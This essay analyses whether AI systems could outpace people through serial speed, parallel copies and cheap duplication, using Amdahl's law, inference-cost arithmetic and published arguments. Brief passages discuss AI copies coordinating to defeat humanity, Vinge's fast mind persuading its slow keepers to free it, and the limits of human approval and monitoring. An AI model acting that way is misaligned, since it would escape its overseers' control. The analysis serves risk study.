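# Speed, parallelism and copying: could AI outpace people who have the best tools?

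## The claim that speed, numbers and copying are enough

The speed argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could far outpace people without reasoning any better than people do. It assumes a machine of ordinary human judgment that thinks faster, works in many copies at once and costs almost nothing to duplicate, whereas most accounts of AI overtaking humanity assume a machine cleverer than any person. If the argument holds, people who relied on tests of how well AI reasons would learn too late that they could no longer compete with it or control it.

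The systems people have in mind today are language models (programs that have learned to read and write from very large amounts of text) and agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies of it at once, each on its own task.

The argument is older than these systems, though. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed serial speed, parallel power and copyability as separate advantages of any mind that runs on a computer. Holden Karnofsky argued more boldly from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He thought AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated to do so. He borrowed cost estimates which implied that the computing power used to train the first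 such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the idea in political terms in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), imagining a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. His geniuses are also smarter than Nobel laureates, so his example combines speed with better judgment.

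### The premises

Without the extra cleverness, the argument goes like this:

1. On any single decision, an AI system chooses about as well as a competent person.
2. It gets through steps that must follow one another many times faster than a person.
3. Many instances of it can work at the same time.
4. Its owner can duplicate it, with all its skills, for little more than the cost of running the copy.
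5. Where a person must approve each step before it takes effect, that person sets the pace.

Therefore AI systems that act without such approval could decisively outpace people, including people who have the best tools.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about approval. Suppose an agent needs one second per step of a task, and a supervisor needs a minute to read and approve each step. Together they complete 59 steps in an hour. A rival who runs the same software without approvals completes 3,600, about 61 times as many.

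The conclusion is vaguer than the premises, because "decisively outpace" has more than one meaning. It can mean winning a contest, as a trading program does when its order arrives a thousandth of a second before a competitor's. It can mean producing more per month. It can also mean acting before anyone can respond, which matters most to people who fear losing control. One of these can easily happen without the others. A firm whose agents write fifty times as much software as its rival's may still have a manager who can switch them off in the evening. A burglar can succeed even if he gets little done all year, because he needs only the fifteen minutes before the police arrive.

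Some writers move rather quickly from claiming an advantage to claiming a decisive one. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the advantages the passage names are in science, technology and strategic planning, not speed. The example supports the general idea that a lopsided advantage can win, but it is weak evidence that an advantage in speed would.

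Sotala argued that a mind running 10% faster than its equal gains more than an extra month of thinking each year, and would therefore outcompete any mind with the same skills and resources. That seems right when they compete at tasks where more thinking helps, but a wheat farmer who thinks 10% faster than another will still harvest in the same week.

### What a tool can pass on to its user

The fair comparison for an AI system is a tool-augmented human, meaning a person or team that uses the best available software, including AI, but makes the decisions. A pocket calculator is far faster than a clerk with a pencil, but this doesn't mean that calculators have outpaced humanity, because the clerk can use one. An advantage of the AI system therefore counts only if the person or team can't get the same advantage by using tools.

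People who use a fast calculating tool do gain its speed. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a load can enter the figures and get an answer in a second, where her grandfather needed a week. She gets the full benefit of the machine's speed because the calculation sits between two decisions of her own, what to ask and what to do about the answer, and neither has to be quick. But if the load is shifting and somebody has to close the bridge within half a second, the same program is useless to her, because she can't read the answer and decide in that time. She can arrange beforehand for a sensor to drop the barrier, but then the machine makes the fast decisions, following a rule she chose when she had time to think.

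*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the tool-augmented human central to its argument. The essay's view, the normal-technology view, is that AI will spread and remain under human control much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If "with the help of AI" covers a person who accepts whatever the AI proposes, this claim can hardly fail, since that person does exactly as well as the AI. They grant that this has already happened in chess, where the human in a mixed team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The claim therefore needs the condition that the tool-augmented human makes the decisions.

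Chess also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of speed in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute machines' superiority at chess to human slowness. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in a 2024 essay on how AI changes the tasks it takes over, attributes it to more sophisticated strategy. His example of machines that are faster without being better is share trading. Both accounts of chess could be partly true, since a program that examines more positions in a given time will also tend to find better moves.

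"Speed" in the argument covers four things. One is reaction time, the delay between a signal and the response to it. An airbag has to inflate before the driver knows she has crashed, so no dashboard display would let her trigger it in time herself.

Serial speed is how fast one system gets through steps that must follow one another. Someone who reads twice as fast finishes a detective novel in half the time, but adding a second reader who starts in the middle doesn't help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind with this advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.

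Throughput is the amount of work finished in a given period. The usual way to raise it is parallelism, which means doing many pieces of work at once. A supermarket with ten tills open instead of one serves about ten times as many customers an hour, though no cashier scans any faster.

Copying makes it easier to add workers. A supermarket that opens a tenth till has to find and train a tenth cashier, but someone can install a navigation app on a tenth phone by pressing a button. Sotala compared the cost of raising a child in the United States, between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years on the figures he used, with the cost of a digital mind, which is only the cost of the hardware to run it.

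A person with AI tools can also buy throughput and copies. A manager with enough money can put a thousand agents to work today, but she can't multiply her own attention by a thousand for the decisions she keeps for herself. She therefore benefits from the agents' numbers only to the extent that those decisions are few compared with the work they govern.

### Approving each step, and other kinds of control

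The kind of control in use determines which decisions a person has to keep. Narayanan and Kapoor define a human in the loop narrowly, as a human who must review and approve every decision or action of the AI. They argue that in most settings, either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor that skips the approvals wins. So the best-known critics of the speed argument accept its premise about approval almost entirely.

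Narayanan and Kapoor deny that approving each step is the only way to stay in charge. Keeping a person in the loop is one form of human oversight, which covers any arrangement by which people monitor, limit or stop a system. Their examples for AI include audits before release, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, access rights that cover only what the task requires, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset threshold. Most of these take little time while things go well. But the person called in still has to arrive in time, and a threshold catches only the kind of failure that somebody thought of when setting it.

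The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to surpass humans by a wide margin. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that controls of this kind suit systems close to human level, but disputes that AI will stay at that level. This concession matters for the speed argument, which assumes human-level judgment, but it leaves open whether the controls would still work on human-level systems that were very fast or very numerous.

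The one real advantage of approving each step is that it stops errors from piling up. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, that a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 independent steps without a mistake only 36.6% of the time. A faster worker with the same reliability makes its first mistake sooner.

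### Amdahl's law and the review queue

How much a slow human step costs is a matter of arithmetic, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. Let a be the share of a job that somebody speeds up and s the factor by which that share gets faster. The whole job then gets faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine of work and one of human review, and an AI system does the work 100 times faster, so a = 0.9 and s = 100. The nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, but the review still takes an hour, so the whole job is about 9.2 times faster. With s = 1,000 it is 9.9 times faster, and no value of s gives more than 10. Once the AI is fast, almost all the remaining gain has to come from shortening the part it does not do. Cutting the review to half an hour makes the job nearly 17 times faster than it was originally,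 even at s = 100.

The maximum overall speedup falls quickly as the share of the work that stays slow grows. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, assumes for illustration that producing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time. A generator that is 20 times faster then speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. Faster generation can also save no time at all. If the review meeting is on Friday, finishing a design on Tuesday instead of Thursday doesn't get it reviewed any sooner.

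Copying runs into the same limit as speed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers divided tasks among language models in advance and timed teams of different sizes. Teams gained the most speed on tasks that split into independent pieces and almost none on tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another. Even on the easily divided tasks, the speed-up was clearly smaller than Amdahl's law allows.

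A standard answer to Amdahl, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and the slow part need not grow as the problems do. In the example, the owner of the fast system could keep the ten-hour day and use nine hours of it for work that would take a person 900 hours. The gain is then about 90 times rather than 9.2, provided that one hour of review is still enough. If every nine hours of that work, measured in human time, needs its own hour of review, the review takes 100 hours and the gain falls back to 9.2.

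Liang thinks that the reading usually does grow with the output. In his model, human effort stays proportional to the size of the task however good the agent becomes, and better agents only lower the human hours per unit of work. He admits that his assumptions already contain this result. His account of when it fails is more useful. Where a machine can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or code with good tests, checking need not take more human time as the output grows. Who or what checks the answer then matters more than how fast the worker is.

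The problem is clearer with a steady flow of work than with a single job. Suppose fifty agents each make six changes a day to a company's software, 300 in all, and one reviewer can check six a day. After the first day, 294 changes are waiting, enough to occupy the reviewer for 49 days. After five working days there are 1,470, about a working year of review. The company still accepts only six changes a day, as many as a single agent could produce, and faster agents only lengthen the queue. The reviewer could get through all 300 in an eight-hour day by spending 96 seconds on each, but that would be rubber-stamping again. Otherwise the company can hire 49 more reviewers, find an automated check it trusts, or accept changes unread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a mild real example, in which human code review became a new bottleneck as Anthropic began to push more code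 through.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that slow steps limit the overall speedup. Even Amodei, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He was very skeptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments can only be sped up so far. The two sides disagree about how much of the work is slow and whether that part has to include a human decision.

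Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the speed argument by saying that high-speed sequential calculation and fast reactions are irrelevant in most areas. They add that in the few tasks that do require superhuman speed, people already give the fast part to narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole system.

Cases from trading, cyber contests, real intrusions, programming and AI research can test both sides, and the same questions apply to each case. Were the reactions fast, or the serial work, or only the total volume? What stayed slow, and how much of the whole did it take up? How clearly had somebody specified the goal? This matters because a machine can check its own work only against a goal it can measure. Who could have stopped the system, and how long did they have?

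## A human-level mind run thousands of times faster

The best-known description of a mind whose only advantage is speed is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom starts with a whole brain emulation, a program that imitates a human brain closely enough to think as a person does. Nobody has built one, but it suits the argument because its judgment would be human by design and its speed would depend only on the hardware. Bostrom supposes that the emulation runs at 10,000 times human speed, in a passage that Milan quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). It could then read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000 times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

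At the lower speed, a book that takes a person eight hours to read takes the emulation 2.9 seconds. A four-hour afternoon gives it 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without a break. At the higher speed, an eight-hour day gives it 8 million hours, or about 913 years.

To show how slow the outside world would seem to a fast mind, Bostrom imagines it watching a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is too long for the speed he assumes, 10,000 times human speed. A cup falls one meter in about 0.45 seconds, which would last about 75 minutes for the fast mind. A three-hour fall would have to start from nearly six meters up. His point still holds, because the friend might need a quarter of a second to react, which is about 40 minutes for the fast mind, long enough to read a paper and order a new cup. Next-day delivery of that cup, however, would take about 27 years of the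 mind's time.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's third chapter, mentions that such a mind might cope with how slow the outside world would seem by having a very small body or living in a virtual world.

Speed is one of three forms of superintelligence in that chapter. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't, and it need not be faster. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind might spend a few centuries of its own time designing a cleverer one. That could well happen, but the advantage over people would then come from better judgment as well as speed.

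*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group of slow ones, since it doesn't have to divide the task or spend time communicating. Someone who looks up a fact online at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one person would. This seems right as long as thinking takes most of the time. If the fact is in one of ten libraries, ten people can visit them all in a morning, but the fast thinker still has to travel between them at normal speed.

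### What fast components establish

The physical case for such speeds is that electronics are much faster than neurons. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog essay in defense of fast machine minds, puts neurons at about 200 firings a second and computer chips at 2 billion, a ratio of ten million. Nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second or less, and *Superintelligence 5* estimates that electronic parts communicate about two million times faster.

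These ratios show that human thinking speed is not a limit set by physics. They don't show that a machine made of fast parts will think fast, because the brain has up to 100 billion neurons working at the same time, and a processor has to update them one at a time. Suppose a processor runs at 2 billion cycles a second and needs only one cycle to update a neuron, though in practice it would need far more. Updating all 100 billion would take 50 seconds. To keep up with neurons that fire 200 times a second, it would have to update them all in a two-hundredth of a second, so it is 10,000 times too slow. It would take 10,000 such processors to match the brain and 100 million to run it at 10,000 times human speed, even if communication between them took no time.

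Nobody knows how much computing a brain's work requires. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations per second. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports a much wider disagreement at a 1992 workshop. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The two guesses differ by a factor of ten million, much larger than Bostrom's 10,000.

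The first human-level machine could be slower than a person. Vinge called this far-fetched because he expected hardware to overtake the brain well before anyone had the right software. An AI system that isn't an emulation doesn't have to work like a brain, so the speed of neurons is a poor guide to how fast it thinks. We have to measure how fast today's language models think.

*Think Twice* makes a better argument based on how slow neurons are. Because each step takes so long, the brain can't quickly perform any computation that needs more than about 100 steps in a row, and many useful computer algorithms need far more. So a machine could do things in a second that no brain could do that fast, but a person with a computer can run those algorithms too.

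### The speed explosion

The idea that machines might outpace people began as an argument about intelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

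Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, attributes the corresponding argument for speed to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines of human intelligence then take over the design work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months and three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so speed would grow without limit within four years, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion.

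Chalmers stresses that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He assumes that added speed alone doesn't count as added intelligence, so a pure speed explosion would leave the machines enormously faster but no more intelligent. He thinks the two would work particularly well together, for instance if each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. He also grants that physics rules out infinite speed.

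Manufacturing would limit the speedup much sooner. Passing 10,000 times the original speed takes 14 doublings, and on Solomonoff's schedule the last one takes about two hours. If building each new generation of computers adds three months to the design time, the 14 doublings take seven and a half years instead of four, and the later ones arrive about every three months. Growth would still be extremely fast, but manufacturing time would limit it until the machines found a way to speed up the factory too. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky, who gave the argument its most quoted wording in 1996, no longer endorses the reasoning from hardware trends.

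Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and one that differs in more than speed strongly superhuman. He argued that even a weakly superhuman mind would be impossible to lock up safely. He asked us to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. Within some years of our own time, we would surely come up with advice that happened to set us free.

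A year of the prisoner's time is 32 seconds for the masters, so they could hardly interrupt the planning. But if they need a minute to read a message, the prisoner waits nearly two years to find out whether it worked. The prisoner can therefore prepare almost without limit but gets very little practice in persuading them. Masters who insist on approving each message do set the pace, which is consistent with the speed argument, but this is poor protection if one well-prepared message is enough to persuade them.

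Sotala later listed other advantages of digital minds besides speed, numbers and copying: perfect cooperation, the transfer of skills, and self-improvement, which includes better algorithms and whole new mental modules. He thinks how quickly a digital mind could exploit these advantages depends heavily on how hardware grows and how easily minds can be modified.

### How speed looks from inside and outside

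Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, asked who would notice a speed explosion. If a computer speeds up an entire virtual world, its inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks speed up along with their thoughts. They notice a difference only if they can observe the real world, where people now seem slower but no less intelligent.

People outside could at first record what happens and study it in slow motion. But at 10,000 times human speed, one hour of events would take 10,000 hours to watch, or nearly 14 months without sleep. Hutter expects the lag to grow until the recording equipment fails too. The fast minds could still choose to communicate at a rate people can follow, but people would then learn only what those minds chose to send.

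Bostrom's example speeds up the mind but not the world around it. Such a mind receives less new information per hour of its own thinking, and has longer to think about each piece. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, up to some limit on what anyone can do with little information. Many programs also give better answers when they have more time, so it is hard to draw a sharp line between speed and intelligence. How much the extra time helps depends on the problem. A perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe is easy to find, and more speed can't improve on it.

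### The fast dog

Vinge himself doubted that speed would be the important part. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would probably still lack human insight. Hutter similarly points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

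The dog example is a good reason to think that some minds can't reach certain ideas by thinking longer. It is a weaker objection to a fast human mind, because a thousand years of human life have produced a great deal of insight. But those years involved many people, and each generation came to the old problems fresh. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of his paper, Vinge wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At 10,000 times human speed, 3,000 years pass in less than four months. Nobody has been able to test his guess, and an owner could restart the mind from an earlier copy, which would have to catch up from its predecessor's notes.

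### "Thinkism" and the waiting time

 

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a more practical objection in *Thinkism* in late 2008. The title is his word for the belief that problems can be solved simply by thinking about them hard enough. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, he argues, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Somebody has to do experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the scientist thinks faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

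Kelly quotes an enthusiast's scenario in which a new AI solves protein design within hours, emails orders to laboratories and receives the finished proteins by courier two days later. Even here, waiting for the proteins takes longer than designing them. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, two days is equivalent to about 55 years, and it would have to wait again if the proteins didn't work the first time.

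*Think Twice* replies that people could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale, in parallel, and with a better choice of what to test. It describes a machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once. Parallel testing reduces the number of rounds, which helps when there are many candidates and each test is short. But it doesn't shorten each round, so somebody who wants to know whether a drug makes mice live longer must still wait for the mice to grow old, however many they test at once.

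Choosing better experiments also reduces the number of rounds needed. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, but that would be an advantage in quality, not speed. A mind that is only faster would have to learn more by thinking longer about each result, so Hutter's limit applies again. The essay's historical examples give some reason to think the limit is far off. Ancient civilizations had the materials for hot-air balloons, and lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope that could show cells. More thinking might have helped in these cases, although we can't tell how many useless ideas people would have had to try.

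The most ambitious reply is simulation, which would run the experiment on a computer. Kelly answers that somebody must still check the simulation against the real thing. *Think Twice* agrees, but adds that once a model has passed, its users can rely on it without repeating the experiments, as engineers do when they design bridges. But simulations need computing time, which also limits many experiments in AI research. For a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-hour calculation on a computer that has not sped up with it lasts more than a year.

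*Think Twice* also makes the admittedly subjective estimate that innovation ran three or four times faster during the Second World War than before it. Some of its examples, such as radar, were well under way before the war. Still, the war suggests that money, urgency and more researchers can shorten the calendar time innovation takes, though by a factor far below the thousands.

Amdahl's law expresses both the objection and the replies in one calculation. Suppose a research program takes a human team ten years, alternating between thinking and waiting for the laboratory, with five years spent on each. A mind 10,000 times faster does the thinking in about four and a half hours, but the laboratory still takes five years, so the program goes only twice as fast. Now suppose better equipment and methods shorten the laboratory work, and the human team can use them too.

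| Laboratory time | Human team | Fast mind | Fast mind's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 5 years | 2 times |
| 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 3 times |
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 6 months | 11 times |
| 18 days | just over 5 years | 18 days | about 100 times |

Kelly and his critics could both accept these numbers and still disagree about which row is realistic. Better laboratory tools help both people and the fast mind, but they widen the gap because only waiting for experiments held the fast mind back, so people may not keep up even with the best tools.

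The calculation overstates the fast mind's advantage, since real scientists also think while their experiments run. If the human team did all its thinking during the five years of laboratory work, it would also finish in five years, and the fast mind would finish no sooner unless someone sped up the laboratory work.

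## How fast today's models run and how many copies there can be

Today's language models write faster than people, but by a factor closer to ten or a hundred than to Bostrom's 10,000. Because of the way these models produce text, making one copy faster is expensive and soon reaches a limit, while running more copies takes only more chips.

### One token at a time

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in units called tokens. To produce a token, a computer uses the parameters and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The hundredth token depends on the ninety-ninth, so the computer can't simply work on both at once.

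In the simplest case, the chip has to fetch every parameter from its memory for every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single chip as the longer of two times:

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of parameters and p is the number of bytes per parameter. B is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b is the number of users it serves at once. The first term is the fetching time and the second is the arithmetic time.

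Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which can be stored at one byte each. To produce a token for one user, Nvidia's H100 chip has to read all of them from memory. It can read at most 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so this takes at least 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. The chip therefore produces at most 47 tokens a second for one user and spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory.

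Operators use that idle time to serve other users, a practice called batching. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, it can apply it to 300 users' texts instead of one, and each user still gets 47 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12 with one user and 4 cents with 300. Beyond about 300 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding users slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

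Real systems gain less from batching. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Long texts are a particular problem. For every new token, the chip also has to reread a stored record of that user's text, and users can't share these records. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts the record at 36 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. With more than seven such users, the records take longer to read than the model, and each additional user slows the others.

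An operator who wants faster answers can split the model among several chips, so that each fetches only part of it. But the chips then have to combine their results four times in each of the model's layers, and the next step can't start until they do. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges per token. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, with two bytes per parameter, 26 chips take 1.6 milliseconds per token for fetching and 2.6 for the exchanges, and so produce 234 tokens a second. With four times as many chips, fetching takes 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges take 5.9 and the speed falls to about 159 tokens a second. So a given model on given chips has a top speed, however much the operator spends.

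Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Doubling the speed of the memory shortens the time per token by only about 20% on short texts, because the exchanges between chips don't get any faster. Over three generations of Nvidia chips, his estimate of the top speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second to 132 and then 152.

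Engineers have partly overcome the limit of generating one token at a time. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, because a model can read many tokens at once. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at about 12% higher cost per token. Mercury 2, from the start-up Inception Labs, goes further by drafting many tokens together and refining them over a few rounds. According to MPost's *Inception Labs Launches Mercury 2*, the company claims more than 1,000 tokens a second.

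### The speeds on sale

The standard services for leading models all run at similar speeds. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services, recorded 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter report *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard output speed from the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". This is a small commercial version of the advantage the speed argument assumes. The gain is often smaller than advertised. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) found in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 had slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, compared with 40 for the standard version. For GPT-6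 Astra, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens a second on live traffic.

Models can run much faster on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed, for a select group of customers. It runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a silicon wafer, with memory right beside the processors. Such a chip can fetch data over 6,000 times as fast as an H100. The gain in tokens per second is much smaller, which fits Erdil's finding that memory is only one of the limits.

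Ordinary chips can also reach such speeds under favorable conditions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) claims 1,000 tokens a second for a model with a trillion parameters. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reports a November 2026 test on an Nvidia rack with a single agent. The same rack had reached 596 tokens a second about a month earlier, so the chips alone don't determine the speed.

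To compare these speeds with human ones, we assume that a token is three quarters of an English word, and that people read 250 words a minute, speak 150 and type 40. These are rough averages, and people type more slowly when they have to work out what to say.

| Service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times reading speed | Times speaking speed | Times typing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
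| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 2,400 | 10 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | 84 | 3,800 | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 135 | 225 | 840 |

A model would need to generate about 33,000 tokens a second to write 10,000 times as fast as a person speaks. That is about 44 times the speed of Ultrafast.

Even the lower speeds are well beyond what a person can follow. One minute of Ultrafast output takes more than two hours to read. But people who make the decisions themselves still want the speed. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Xie and colleagues work, spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on the fast version of Opus 4.6. Many of its engineers refused to upgrade to Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Erdil could match the speeds providers chose only by assuming that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much to the customer.

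### Why tokens per second is not thinking speed

Models that reason before they answer write out their working first, and the user waits for that too, so the table doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra thinks 16 times as fast as a person. A model that needs 20,000 tokens of working for a problem takes about six minutes at 54 tokens a second. An expert who recognizes the problem may need ten seconds and hardly any words. A model that is twice as fast as another but needs three times as many tokens will finish later.

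The comparison understates the model's advantage in reading. A model can process a document's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. It could begin commenting within seconds on a contract that takes a lawyer an hour to read, although it would write its comments one token at a time.

Agents also spend time waiting for other programs. Suppose a programming task takes 30,000 tokens and ten minutes of automatic tests. At 54 tokens a second, the whole task takes about 19 minutes, and at 750 it takes just under 11. Generating the tokens 14 times as fast makes the whole task only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei likewise qualifies his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed, noting that the response time of the physical world or of other software may slow the AI down.

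OpenAI describes a more favorable case from its own research, where staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. It says Ultrafast could allow several such rounds in a working day. This is plausible when the model's own work takes up most of that time, but OpenAI is selling the service and gives no measurements.

### How many copies the training compute could run

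Training a model is a large one-time expense, after which the developer pays only for the computing each copy uses. Epoch AI's essay *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, March 2025) puts the usual number of chips at tens of thousands for training and a few dozen for each running copy.

Those few dozen chips can run many copies at once, where a "copy" means another worker with the same skills. With batching, hundreds of conversations share one set of parameters, and each needs extra memory only for its own text. Erdil calculates that in one efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3, 54 chips serve 247 requests at once, each at 116 tokens a second, or between four and five copies per chip. He assumes short texts, and long ones would reduce the number.

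Karnofsky estimated on Cold Takes that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 317 million years, which is enough to run 317 million copies for one year. Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, though neither is its central estimate. The training figure is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036, the year in which Karnofsky imagined the system arriving, and the figure for running it is about a tenth of the report's central value.

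We can redo the calculation for a current model without knowing its size. By the usual rule, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running the model takes two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The compute that trained a model can therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the training text contained. If we assume DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute could produce about 90 trillion. One copy writing 78.1 tokens a second without a break produces 2.5 billion a year, so the training compute could run about 37,000 copies for a year.

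| Model | Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level system | 10<sup>30</sup> (assumed) | 10<sup>14</sup> (assumed) | 317 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> (assumes 30 trillion training tokens) | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> (from its reported size and speed) | 37,000 |
| A larger model | 10<sup>27</sup> (assumed) | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> (assumed) | 1.6 million |

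Karnofsky's number is so much higher because his training run is more than 100,000 times as large as the one assumed for DeepSeek, but his system needs only 13 times as much computation to run. The figures in the two lower rows are also on the high side, because they assume that chips do as much useful arithmetic when a model is writing text as when it is being trained. Erdil estimates that chips do only a third to a fifth as much useful arithmetic when a model is writing as when it is reading. If training is about as efficient as reading, DeepSeek's figure falls from 37,000 copies to between 7,000 and 12,000.

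On the other hand, a copy that runs all year runs for more than four times the hours a full-time employee works. The developer also doesn't have to spread the compute over a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies for the next three months.

Being able to run 37,000 copies doesn't make them equal to 37,000 employees. Karnofsky was counting copies of a system that could do anything a person can do remotely by computer, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro may be good at one part of a job and poor at another. How much extra copies add also depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

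Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" rests on similar arithmetic. He expects that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances, a number he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. The third row of the table suggests that "millions" is reasonable for a training run of that size, though the calculation doesn't measure how capable the copies would be.

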